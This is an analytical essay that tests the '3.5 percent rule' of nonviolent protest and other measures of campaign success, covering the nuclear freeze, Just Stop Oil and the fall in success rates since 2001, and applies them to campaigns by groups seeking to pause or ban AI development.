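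The proposal also contains a second plan that doesn't require 3.5 percent of the population. Stop AI writes that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. It says the British climate group Just Stop Oil won a demand with far less than 1 percent of the population. If that is right, Stop AI has little reason to recruit millions of people. Elsewhere the group makes the much more modest claim that the 3.5 percent statistic is "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest", and admits that civil disobedience may not work.

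### From 5 percent to 3.5 percent

The idea of a threshold is older than NAVCO. In his 1995 book *The Rebel's Dilemma*, the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5 percent of a population could topple a government, and that no opposition movement could mobilise more than that. His second claim comes from the free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from a successful revolution whether or not they took part, so most people leave the risks to others.

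Two years after the 2011 book came out, Chenoweth said in a talk in Boulder, Colorado (reposted as *Conferencia de Erica Chenoweth el 21 de septiembre de 2013*), that the threshold was probably lower than 5 percent. No campaign in the data had failed after reaching the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population, and every campaign that passed that level was nonviolent.

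A note to the published text defines the figure differently, as the highest number of people observed directly confronting the opponent at a peak event. A campaign that holds one large protest therefore gets the same figure as one that holds a protest of that size every week. Activists adopted the word "sustained" anyway. *The rule of 3.5% has been broken* (Tanner, 2021) explains that the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere had always described the figure as sustained participation because Chenoweth did so in the talk.

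Another small change of wording made the claim sound like a law. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, which promotes the study of civil resistance, introduces a video of the talk by saying that no government "can withstand" a challenge by 3.5 percent of its population without accommodating the movement or disintegrating. Stop AI's link for its "study" goes to the Center's website, and probably to this video. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, a short paper that first appeared in 2020, writes instead that no government "has withstood" such a challenge. This wording describes the past, and Chenoweth calls the rule "a tendency, rather than a law".

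Stated carefully, the rule describes how campaigns with maximalist goals turned out when the largest crowd observed at a single event exceeded 3.5 percent of the country's population. An overview by the Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, quotes Chenoweth's warning that the rule may not apply to reform movements with other kinds of goals.

The warning has had limited effect. In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (2020), Matthews made a similar objection to the climate group Extinction Rebellion's use of the rule. Five years later, the Center for American Progress' *How Peaceful Protest by Just 3.5 Percent of Americans* told opponents of the Trump administration that turnout at this level makes demands on issues such as health care nearly impossible to ignore. The think tank also lists 323 "instances where transformative change occurred" when 3.5 percent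 or less of the population mobilised. But 323 is the total number of campaigns in version 1.1, and most of them failed.

### A record of about ten campaigns

Very few campaigns have reached 3.5 percent. Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy* reports that the eleventh largest campaign in NAVCO was the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation, which mobilised an estimated 3.45 percent of Palestinians in 1990. At most ten campaigns in that version of the data can therefore have reached 3.5 percent. The dataset records the intifada as a failure.

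Ten successes out of ten does not establish that campaigns of this size always succeed. If such campaigns failed one time in ten, the chance of ten successes in a row would still be about 35 percent (0.9^10).

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. This equals 5 percent, a conventional cut-off for calling a result unlikely, when *f* is 0.26, so a perfect record in ten campaigns is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26 percent. An organiser who hears that no such campaign has ever failed will probably assume a rate much closer to zero.

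Chenoweth has since found two campaigns that exceeded 3.5 percent participation and failed, in Brunei and Bahrain. Newer versions of NAVCO also contain more campaigns, so the number above that threshold has probably risen. This table shows how the upper limit changes under different assumptions about that number.

| Campaigns above 3.5 percent | Failures | Observed failure rate | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
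|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 12 | 2 | 17% | 44% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 28% |

Even 20 would be a small part of the record, since Chenoweth's article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports 628 maximalist mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019.

These limits also depend on treating each campaign as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates how much evidence there is. Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic and the fall of communism in Albania all passed 3.5 percent, and all three happened as Soviet power in Europe was collapsing. They are weaker evidence than three successes in unrelated countries and decades would be.

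Convergence describes many of the turnout figures as close to guesswork, especially for earlier decades. An error of a few thousand people could put the intifada above 3.5 percent, which would mean the rule had an exception from the start.

### Bahrain, Brunei and other failures

Bahrain is the clearest exception. Chenoweth reports that its 2011–14 movement "appears to have decisively failed" despite a peak turnout of over 6 percent of the population. Brunei's 1962 revolt reached about 4 percent, according to Tanner's account of the same paper. The Brunei rebels were armed, which may be why Chenoweth's summary of the paper mentions only Bahrain as a nonviolent exception.

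The movements in Bahrain and Brunei were short-lived and faced monarchs with strong foreign backing, from Saudi Arabia and Britain respectively. Both countries are also very small. Brunei had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants in 1962, so 4 percent was fewer than 4,000 people. These are sensible reasons to consider the two cases unusual, but almost any failure has unusual features if one looks for them afterwards. If each failure is excluded on those grounds, no failure can count as evidence against the rule.

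The Brunei revolt took place within the period that version 1.1 covers, so Chenoweth could say in 2013 that no campaign above 3.5 percent had failed only because the data left the revolt out or recorded it differently. A single missing failure was enough to break the rule. Claims that something has never happened are much more vulnerable to gaps in the record than comparisons of average success rates are.

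Critics have proposed further exceptions. The New World's *The “3.5% rule” needs protesting* cites Hong Kong, where two million of about seven million people protested, and Belarus, where it puts peak turnout at 10 percent or more. Neither is as clear an exception as Bahrain. The organisers in Hong Kong gave the figure of two million, while the police estimated 338,000, which would still be about 4.5 percent of the population. In Belarus, 10 percent would be over 900,000 people, but press estimates of the largest rallies in Minsk were closer to 200,000, or about 2 percent.

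The New World also writes that the Hong Kong protesters achieved none of their aims, but the government did withdraw the extradition bill that had set off the protests. It refused their larger demands, including free elections. This case may be especially relevant to people who want to change a law, because the movement defeated a bill without changing who governs. Even an accurate record of how often large crowds bring down governments could therefore be a poor guide to how often they change policy.

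Campaigns can win without reaching 3.5 percent, and Chenoweth notes that most successful nonviolent mass movements did. Version 1.1 contains about 55 nonviolent successes, so if at most ten campaigns passed the threshold, at least four in five of the successes fell short of it. A movement that treats 3.5 percent as a requirement for winning may give up, or wait for more participants, when it could already win something.

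### How the pattern could arise without a threshold

Large campaigns win more often, and size plausibly helps, partly by winning over people the government relies on. In the 2013 talk, Chenoweth described a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot at the crowds in Belgrade in 2000 because, he said, he knew his kids were there.

But the rule is a stronger claim than saying that size helps. The same record could appear if nothing special happened at 3.5 percent, or even if the crowds made no difference.

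People may join a campaign because it already looks likely to win, which could produce the 3.5 percent pattern even if crowd size had no effect on the outcome. In a hypothetical set of 100 governments facing protests, 20 are about to fall whatever the protesters do, because the army has lost patience or the money has run out, and the other 80 are secure. People have some sense of which governments are weak, and they feel safer staying at home when the government looks strong. Crowds might therefore pass 3.5 percent in eight of the 20 weak countries and in none of the secure ones. Every campaign above 3.5 percent would then win, and most winning campaigns would be below it, which matches the original claim.

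Chenoweth's talk includes a milder example of this process, in which Chenoweth waits at home to see how many people turn up in the square, stays in if there are six and perhaps goes out if there are 6,000. A crowd's size depends partly on what people think will happen next. Commons Library's *Protest Movements* summarises research by the Social Change Lab, which acknowledges that a protest may succeed because it is large, or be large because people expect it to succeed.

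A movement's existing popularity could produce both the large turnout and the victory, just as it may confound the comparison of tactics. When 3.5 percent of a population protests, many more people probably agree with the protesters, and the government may be responding to all of them.

Tanner gives a rough idea of the ratio of supporters to participants. An estimated 15 to 26 million Americans joined the Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020, which Tanner treats as about 6 percent of the population, while support for the movement reached 67 percent. That is one participant for every 11 supporters. At the same ratio, a movement would need the support of about 39 percent of the population for 3.5 percent to protest. It would need even more support to reach 3.5 percent at a single event, because the 2020 figure covers a whole summer of protests.

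Chenoweth makes a similar point about organisation, that momentum, leadership and staying power often come before a campaign reaches 3.5 percent and probably matter as much as its size. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) adds two more factors, tolerant or incompetent policing and help from major institutions. All of these are also potential confounders, because they might contribute to both a campaign's turnout and its success.

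Aiming for the threshold could therefore make it a worse guide. The organisers in Chenoweth's data had never heard of the rule. Most also worked before the internet made it easy to gather a crowd, so they had to spend months or years building networks, and a turnout of 3.5 percent was evidence that they had done so. A group that now gets the same turnout through a viral post will lack those networks. The Commons Library quotes Chenoweth as saying that "no one knows whether the rule will hold once people consciously attempt" to reach it. A campaign that pursues the number while ignoring everyone else may become "a loud but wildly unpopular minority", a phrase Tanner takes from Chenoweth's paper.

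The 3.5 percent figure also came from the same campaigns that people cite as proof of it. Politics Outdoors reports that Chenoweth acknowledged the figure was an observation that nobody had derived from a theory or tested. Anyone can find such a threshold in a list where larger campaigns tend to win, by ranking the campaigns by size and drawing a line just above the largest one that failed. Drawing the line there guarantees that every campaign above it succeeded.

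The failed campaign with the highest participation on the list was apparently the intifada, which peaked at 3.45 percent. Convergence points out that, taken literally, the rule implies that the 150,000 Palestinians who took part would have ended the occupation if they had numbered 152,000. If the intifada had peaked at 2.9 percent and no other large campaign had failed, activists might now be talking about a 3 percent rule.

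A proper test would set the threshold first and then check it against campaigns that weren't used to choose it. Bahrain's movement is close to such a test because it began in 2011, after the period that version 1.1 covers. The movement failed, which counts against a rule whose appeal was that it had no exceptions, though one failure doesn't show that crowds are useless.

### Twelve million people

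When Chenoweth gave the talk in 2013, 3.5 percent of the US population was almost 11 million people. It is now about 12 million, and no recent American protest with a careful count has come close to that number.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth helps to run, collects reports of crowd sizes across the United States. According to Harvard Kennedy School, it estimates that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on June 14, 2025, at more than 2,150 demonstrations. The Center for American Progress uses a figure of 5 million. Organisers estimate that nearly 7 million people joined the next round of protests, in October 2025.

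| Protest | People | Share of the US population |
|---|---|---|
| The 3.5 percent threshold | 12 million | 3.5% |
| No Kings, June 2025 (Crowd Counting Consortium) | 2 to 4.8 million | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| No Kings, October 2025 (organisers' estimate) | nearly 7 million | about 2% |

Stop AI would therefore need two and a half to six times as many people as the June protests drew. Those protests had a famous opponent whom tens of millions of people had voted against months before. Polls found that over 90 percent of the protesters in June and October leaned left and had voted for the Democrats in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). So a crowd of several million can still come from a fairly narrow part of the public, and its size alone doesn't prove broad support. An AI campaign that needs votes from both parties in Congress would have to look at who came as well as how many.

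AI protests are still far from this scale. The 50 rallies in October's walkout to "freeze AI" would have had to average 240,000 people to reach the 12 million that Stop AI's plan requires. About two dozen people came to the one in San Francisco. Even if every rally had drawn 1,000, the total would have been 50,000, less than half of 1 percent of the number required.

Stop AI argues that its goal seems possible, citing 2023 surveys in which 72 percent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 percent said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. If one in 11 of that 63 percent took part, as in the Black Lives Matter comparison, turnout would be well above 3.5 percent. But the 2020 protests followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video, and many participants had personal experience of the police. Agreeing with a pollster about superintelligence may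 not reflect a strong feeling. Judging by the polls, persuading people to protest would probably be harder than persuading them that AI is dangerous.

Whether a threshold exists also affects how a small group should spend its money. If governments gave way at 3.5 percent and ignored anything less, growing from 10,000 protesters to 100,000 would achieve nothing by itself, and a group with no realistic path to 12 million would do better to put its effort elsewhere. If influence grows gradually with size, the extra 90,000 people would help, particularly if many of them live in the districts of legislators who are undecided on an AI bill. NAVCO doesn't support the idea of a threshold, since most of its successful nonviolent campaigns won with less than 3.5 percent. It also can't confirm that influence grows gradually in campaigns about legislation, because it hardly covers them.

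## What counts as success, with the nuclear freeze as an example

Researchers can usually tell easily whether a campaign has brought down a government. President Marcos's rule, for example, ended when he fled the Philippines in 1986. Campaigns to change a policy seldom have such clear outcomes, so their success rates depend heavily on the rule researchers use to score them.

### Two scoring rules

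NAVCO counts a campaign as a success only if it had a discernible effect and reached its goal within two years of ending. The middle category, "limited success", covers results such as limited autonomy for a movement that wanted independence. Chenoweth and Stephan scored the rest as failures, including campaigns still going in 2006, such as West Papua's campaign against Indonesian rule, which began in 1964.

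Coders will probably agree that a crowd had a discernible effect if it surrounded the palace and the dictator fled that night. They have much more room to disagree about a movement's effect on a law that took six years to pass and had dozens of sponsors.

Most of the 53 American protest groups in Gamson's random sample wanted something less than the fall of a government, so he needed a measure of success that fit those goals. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he asked separately whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it claimed to represent gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath (Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). The two answers combine to give four possible outcomes.

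| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response | Co-optation |
| No acceptance | Preemption | Collapse |

NAVCO's three categories don't distinguish preemption, such as an employer raising wages to keep a union out, from co-optation, such as an employer giving the union's leaders seats on a committee and changing nothing else. However, Gamson's definition of new advantages doesn't require the group to have caused them, and critics objected that he had not solved the problem of linking outcomes to what the groups did.

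### What Gamson found

*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, reports that 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Groups with a single issue did better than those with several. So did groups that were centralised, had a formal bureaucracy and avoided internal splits. Groups that wanted to displace their opponents did worse. In Fuller's example, labour groups that sought concessions from employers had some success, but early ones that wanted workers to take over the companies did not.

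By this standard, Stop AI's demand that governments disband companies devoted to general-purpose AI is a bad sign for its chances. But the scoring may explain part of the pattern, because a group that asks for less has to win less to count as successful. Suppose one group asks AI companies for an annual safety report and gets it, while another asks for a ban and gets a strict licensing system. If success means getting what they asked for, the first group succeeded and the second failed, even though the second probably changed more.

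Gamson also found that groups that used violence succeeded more often, while those that suffered it did worse. He published his data, so other researchers could test these results with better statistics. Steedly and Foley confirmed several of them in 1979, but a willingness to use sanctions against opponents ranked last among the five factors they linked to success. In 1980 Jack Goldstone disputed some of Gamson's scoring, reanalysed the data, and found that neither tactics nor organisation had any effect and that groups tended to win during national crises. Mirowsky and Ross disagreed in 1981, finding that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than its circumstances or outside help.

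In 1992 Frey and colleagues ran the analysis with Gamson's original scores, with Goldstone's changes and with their own. They found that groups did better if they avoided splits and didn't try to displace their opponents. These findings have the best support, though they come from groups active before 1946, a large share of which were trade unions. The evidence that violence helps is much weaker. The apparent benefit disappeared in Goldstone's analysis, and Giugni cites separate studies that linked violence to worse results in American and Italian strikes, and one that linked it to better results in French strikes.

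Later researchers have mostly dropped or modified Gamson's two measures. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that a group with far-reaching goals can fail to achieve its programme and still win a great deal for the people it represents. They prefer to divide lawmaking into four stages, and a movement can succeed at one stage but fail at the next. The stages are getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping a bill's content, passing it and putting it into effect.

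### Scoring the freeze

The US campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze shows how much the choice of rule matters. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) traces the campaign to a coalition that formed in the late 1970s, when veterans of the civil rights and anti-war movements joined older "Ban the Bomb" activists and newer critics of nuclear power. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month.

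In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". In it she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop all testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft that carry them. That November, 59 percent of voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts backed the idea. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an article in The Nation, reports that similar proposals later went to about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people, about 0.4 percent of the population, marched to Central Park in New York in what was then the largest protest in American history.

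In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Within weeks, it also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. But in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

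NAVCO would exclude the nuclear freeze campaign because its goal was a policy change. A coder who applied NAVCO's and Gamson's rules to it anyway could score it in any of these ways.

| Rule | What the coder decides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NAVCO | The goal was a complete halt, and the treaty was not a concession to the campaign | Failure |
| NAVCO | The treaty was a significant concession that the campaign helped to win | Limited success |
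| Gamson | The treaty was a new advantage, but Reagan never accepted the campaign as a legitimate voice | Preemption |
| Gamson | The treaty was a new advantage, and the House vote showed acceptance | Full response |

A coder who thought the campaign's real goal was to lower the risk of nuclear war could even call the campaign a full success under NAVCO's rule. The coders in all these cases could agree on every date and vote.

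The score also depends on the time limit and on which date we choose for the campaign's end. If it ended when it lost momentum after Reagan's re-election in 1984, two years had passed before anyone signed the treaty. If it ended in 1987, when its national organisation merged with another peace group, the treaty falls inside the limit. A longer limit would improve the score further, because the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. But the Cold War was over by then, so it would be odd to give the freeze campaign most of the credit.

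Judging the campaign by Amenta and colleagues' four stages is more informative. The campaign did extremely well at putting a freeze on the agenda and got a version of it through one house of Congress, but it never won a freeze that could be put into effect.

### Did the freeze lead to the treaty?

The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty* makes the boldest claim for the protesters in its title, and credits millions of antinuclear activists with forcing Western governments to respond. In Fuller's summary, the political scientist David Meyer makes a more detailed case that the freeze campaign made Reagan soften his rhetoric about fighting and winning a nuclear war and strengthened supporters of arms control in Congress, and that these changes eventually led to the treaty.

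The change in rhetoric is the easiest part to believe because it came quickly. Early in Reagan's presidency, officials spoke of winning a nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, and one promised that everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". By April 1982, as the freeze spread through town meetings and state ballots, Reagan was saying that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one.

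The treaty is harder to credit to the campaign. Reagan had offered its basic terms in November 1981, seven months before the march in New York: the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. That offer led to the 1987 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. Protest may still have influenced him, since huge crowds had marched against the missiles in Bonn and London the month before his offer. But in that case, much of the credit belongs to European movements, whose main aim was to keep the new missiles out of their own countries.

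Many conservatives believe the treaty came about because the freeze failed. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, which gave the Soviets a reason to trade theirs away. If both sides had frozen their arsenals in 1982, the Soviet missiles would have stayed in place, and NATO would have had no new missiles to bargain with.

The Soviet side matters at least as much. Moscow rejected Reagan's offer for years, walked out of the talks when NATO's missiles arrived, and agreed only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. American protest had been fading for some time by then, so the change of Soviet leader explains the timing of the agreement better than the protests do. The campaign could still have helped by making arms control popular enough for Reagan to pursue it and for the Senate to approve the result.

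The freeze movement may also have helped bring about a weapons programme its supporters hated. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a costly plan to shoot down incoming missiles. It offered frightened voters another way out of the nuclear danger and took much of the freeze's momentum. If public fear of nuclear war helped persuade Reagan to launch the programme, it was partly a consequence of the movement.

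*How Social Movements Matter* (Giugni, McAdam and Tilly, 1999) suggests ways to make such judgements less arbitrary. It recommends collecting evidence on rulers, parties, interest groups, the media and opposing movements as well as on the protesters, comparing similar movements in different places, and tracing each step between the protest and the result. For the freeze, this kind of evidence supports the view that the campaign affected what Reagan said and what Congress debated. The campaign's contribution to the treaty remains very uncertain, and we can't observe what would have happened without it.

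### The freeze as a model for AI campaigns

Irreplaceable presents the freeze as a clear success. On its page for the October walkout, it says that experts called the freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This suggests that the march quickly eased tensions, but relations got worse. In the autumn of 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, NATO's missiles arrived and the Soviets left the negotiations. The treaty came five and a half years after the march, whereas Irreplaceable's plan is for a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days of taking office.

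Lovely makes a better case for the model. Forsberg's demand was ambitious and applied to both sides, and it was simple enough to understand without following technical arguments about particular missiles. It attracted retired admirals, pacifists, labour unions and advocates of a balanced budget. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who concluded that religious groups were its most significant backers.

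This helps explain why so many people supported the freeze, but the things that attract supporters may not change policy. Amenta and colleagues report that conditions that help a movement mobilise often cause it problems after it has won attention, and that protest has most influence at the agenda-setting stage. The freeze fits this pattern well, because a demand broad enough for both admirals and pacifists to support also let members of Congress vote for a freeze and then for the MX missile. "Freeze AI" could have the same weakness, since a legislator could endorse the slogan and still vote against any limit on training a particular model.

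*Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), a National Review article, takes the opposite view of the precedent. It describes the people who want to freeze AI as the technology's "most dogmatic opponents" and recalls the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer was criticizing the demand. Even if he was right that a freeze would have been bad policy, the campaign might have been good at getting politicians to respond, and strategists can learn from a movement whose aims they reject. The conservative account of the treaty is a more serious challenge to AI campaigners who cite the freeze, because it implies that the protesters contributed mainly by failing to get what they wanted.

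### Just Stop Oil and the North Sea

In its proposal, Stop AI uses a more recent example. It says that Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads and company entrances, "successfully pressured the UK parliament" into issuing no new oil and gas licences, and concludes that these tactics work for winning high-level political demands.

Just Stop Oil got most of what it first asked for. In 2022 it demanded that the government stop approving new fossil fuel projects. The Labour Party promised in 2023 to issue no new licences for oil and gas exploration, repeated the promise in its manifesto and won the general election of July 2024. The policy changed when the new government took office, without a vote in Parliament to end licensing. Labour also promised not to revoke existing licences, whereas Just Stop Oil wanted the government to refuse consent for new projects even on fields that companies had already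 licensed.

A generous coder applying NAVCO's rule could say that the campaign achieved its goal in time. It is less clear whether the campaign had a discernible effect, because Labour's promise has several other possible explanations. In 2021 the International Energy Agency published a route to net zero emissions that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Denmark had ended new licensing rounds in 2020, more than a year before Just Stop Oil existed. Greenpeace and other groups had been fighting North Sea projects for years, both in court and through protest.

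The change of government is probably the most important of these. The Conservatives faced the same blockades as Labour but issued more licences and passed tougher laws against protest. If the blockades had been decisive, one would expect them to have moved the party in power. Labour may instead have adopted the policy because it suited the party's existing climate plans.

Just Stop Oil may still have made a difference. Its protests kept new drilling in the news while Labour was writing its policy. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, condemned the group's tactics, but politicians seldom admit that a blockade influenced them. Surveys that measure how the protests affected public opinion can't show why Labour made its promise.

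The German case counts against Stop AI's conclusion. Last Generation, a climate group with similar methods, began blocking roads there in 2022 and later demanded a motorway speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, which Germany didn't introduce. Anyone who looks only at the British case will think blockades work, just as a dataset without failures makes any tactic look good.

### Why AI goals are harder to score

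Some AI demands are easy to score. For example, an accountant could check whether Anthropic had met Callender's demand that it put most of its money into lobbying for a treaty. Irreplaceable wants "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and explains "a say" as letting everyday Americans decide how and where AI gets used. It is hard to name a bill that would clearly achieve that or clearly fall short.

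Irreplaceable's plan calls for a legal barrier by 2030 against AI that puts people and the planet at risk. A coder could easily check whether Congress had met the deadline. But suppose Congress passes a law in 2029 that requires safety tests and lets companies design their own. One coder might call that a success because the rules are binding, and another might call it a failure because the rules don't stop anything.

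Members of a coalition may also disagree about whether it succeeded. Giugni and colleagues warn against assuming that every part of a movement wants the same thing. A law that limited AI in hospitals could be a major victory for the nurses' union that joined the October walkout but almost worthless to a group that fears human extinction.

A law can also lose its force after campaigners win it. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden issued it. NAVCO's rule sets a deadline for achieving a goal but no minimum time for keeping it, so an advocate who wanted such an order could have recorded a success in 2024 and lost it a year later. Scoring each of the four stages separately, and updating the scores every few years, would at least show the loss.

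Pauses make this problem harder because they are supposed to end. If companies stopped training larger models for six months and then resumed, a campaign for a pause would have succeeded, but a campaign for a ban would have failed. The pause would also be much more valuable if regulators used the time to write safety rules than if companies spent it building data centres.

It would also be hard to tell who caused the pause. On September 12, 2026, more than a month before the walkout, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "We must slow the pace" of improvements in AI capabilities. Irreplaceable quotes this on the walkout page to support its demand. If Anthropic does slow down in 2027, it will have done so after the walkout and Callender's hunger strike, but Amodei's statement came before the walkout, much as Reagan's missile offer came before the march in New York. Campaigners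 could make this easier to judge by recording now what each company and legislator has already promised, so that they can later tell whether a position is new.

Many campaigners ultimately want to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a policy has prevented. The walkout page quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Suppose the chance is 10 percent without a treaty and 5 percent with one. The treaty would be enormously valuable, but ten safe years would be very weak evidence that it had worked, because the decade would pass safely 90 percent of the time without it and 95 percent of the time with it. A dataset could not settle the argument between supporters who said the treaty had saved the world and critics who said the danger had never been real.

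## The fall in success rates since 2001

Even when researchers score every campaign by the same rule, the success rate depends heavily on the decade. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that about 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with under 34 percent since 2010. The widely cited 53 percent average covers 1900 to 2006, so it includes the best decade on record and excludes most of the decline.

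Armed campaigns have done even worse. Only 8 percent have succeeded since 2010, continuing a decline that began in the 1970s. Chenoweth points out that nonviolent campaigns now succeed four times as often as armed ones, compared with twice as often over the whole period since 1900. The ratio grew because the success rate of armed campaigns became so small. The gap between the two rates is about 26 percentage points, almost the same as in the 2011 book.

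### What each figure counts

Chenoweth and Shay date the decline from 2001, using version 2.1 of NAVCO, which ends in 2013. In a 2022 article based on version 1.4, Chenoweth reports that maximalist nonviolent campaigns had "their lowest success rates in more than a century". A 2022 Chief Organizer blog post, *Protests Aren’t Movements*, quotes press figures from the same project that put the success rate at perhaps one in six for the early 2020s. Sojourners' *Why Today’s Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful* gives an earlier set of Chenoweth's figures. The bleakest figure is from the Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which says that mass movements "demanding democracy" have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010.

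| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Shay | Maximalist campaigns, 1945–2013 | Nonviolent success rate lower since 2001 |
| Sojourners | "Major nonviolent movements" | About 70% in the 1990s, 30% in 2010–17 |
| *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* | Maximalist campaigns, 1900–2019, from two merged datasets | 65% in the 1990s, under 34% since 2010 |
| Chief Organizer | Movements demanding "systemic change" | Two in three in the early 2000s, one in three by the end of the 2010s, perhaps one in six in the early 2020s |
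| Ash Center | Movements "demanding democracy" since 2010 | About 90% defeated |

The first four roughly agree, though they differ on whether the peak came in the 1990s or the early 2000s. The Lab's figure doesn't fit them. Suppose 60 nonviolent campaigns ended in the 2010s and 20 of them won. Even if the next 40 all failed, the success rate across all 100 would be 20 percent, twice what the Lab's figure implies. The Lab doesn't define defeat or say how many cases it counted. It may count a campaign as a success only if lasting democracy follows, in which case Sudan's 2019 uprising would be a defeat because the army took back power two years after the president fell. Until the Lab explains the figure, strategists shouldn't quote it as a NAVCO success rate.

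The decline can disappear when success is measured per year of campaigning instead of per campaign. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg 2023), a graduate student's paper, used version 2.1 and found success in 19.5 percent of nonviolent campaign-years between 1945 and 1999, and in 21.6 percent between 2000 and 2013. Holmberg attributes the rise to shorter campaigns. For example, if 100 campaigns last three years each and 60 win, 20 percent of the campaign-years contain a win. If the next 100 last two years each and only 40 win, the figure is still 20 percent.

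Those percentages also imply about 50 wins in the first 55 years and 37 in the next 14. Peaceful movements won more often per year in the later period, but their success rate fell because the number of movements grew even faster.

### Smaller crowds and weaker organisation

Chenoweth attributes most of the fall to changes in the movements themselves, starting with their size. In the 1980s, the average nonviolent campaign drew 2 percent of the population at its peak. That share rose to 2.7 percent in the 1990s and was 1.3 percent after 2010. Holmberg found a similar drop in headcounts, from a mean of about 581,000 participants before 2000 to 155,000 afterwards. A few very large campaigns raise the earlier mean, since the largest campaign before 2000 had 10 million participants, compared with 2 million in the later period.

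*Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a newer dataset, Opposition Movements and Groups. Average campaign size fell during the years when protest was most effective and rose after 2010, when it was least effective. The dataset sorts campaigns into six size bands, whereas Chenoweth measures crowds as a share of the population, so both findings could be right. But an explanation that holds for only one measure of crowd size isn't secure. Crowds may also be small partly because a campaign already seems unlikely to succeed.

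Chenoweth's second explanation is that movements rely too heavily on street demonstrations and neglect general strikes and other forms of noncooperation, which disrupt the economy and can win quicker concessions. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) lists boycotts and strikes among the predictors of victory that Chenoweth and other researchers have identified. That supports using boycotts and strikes, but doesn't show that movements now use them less. Chenoweth's 2020 article gives no figures for this change, and Holmberg found no data to test it over the whole period.

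A related explanation is that crowds gathered quickly through social media often lack a coalition that can plan, negotiate and keep people involved after the march. Social media posts also help the police identify organisers. Chenoweth has also suggested that many of the groups taking up nonviolent methods were new to them and lacked skill (Waging Nonviolence, 2017). *Pillars of protest*, a report published by Norway's development agency, Norad, finds that movements do better when they grow out of existing organisations or have their support.

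The timing doesn't fit this explanation either. Dahl and colleagues measured the share of campaigns in which identifiable leaders or organisations, such as trade unions, were central to coordination. That share fell while protest was at its most effective and rose after 2010. Vullers and colleagues found that in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, organisations were more often involved in protests of over 1,000 people than in small ones, so huge protests with no organisation behind them may be less common than the explanation implies. However, neither measure detects organisational weakness very well, because a union can coordinate a march and still be unable to sustain a six-month strike.

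### Violent flanks and cleverer governments

The share of nonviolent campaigns with a violent flank stayed between 30 and 35 percent from the 1970s until 2010, then rose to more than half. This rise can explain only a small part of the decline in success rates. In Chenoweth and Schock's data, campaigns with a violent flank succeeded about 14 percentage points less often than those without one. Even if the flanks caused that whole difference, a 20-point rise in the share of campaigns with one would lower the overall success rate by only about 3 points.

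Holmberg found that nonviolent discipline rose from 79 percent of campaign-years before 2000 to 86 percent afterwards. His measure counts a campaign as disciplined if it had no violent flank or clearly rejected the one it had, so violent flanks and discipline can both increase. His data end in 2013 and lack this information for about a third of the later campaign-years.

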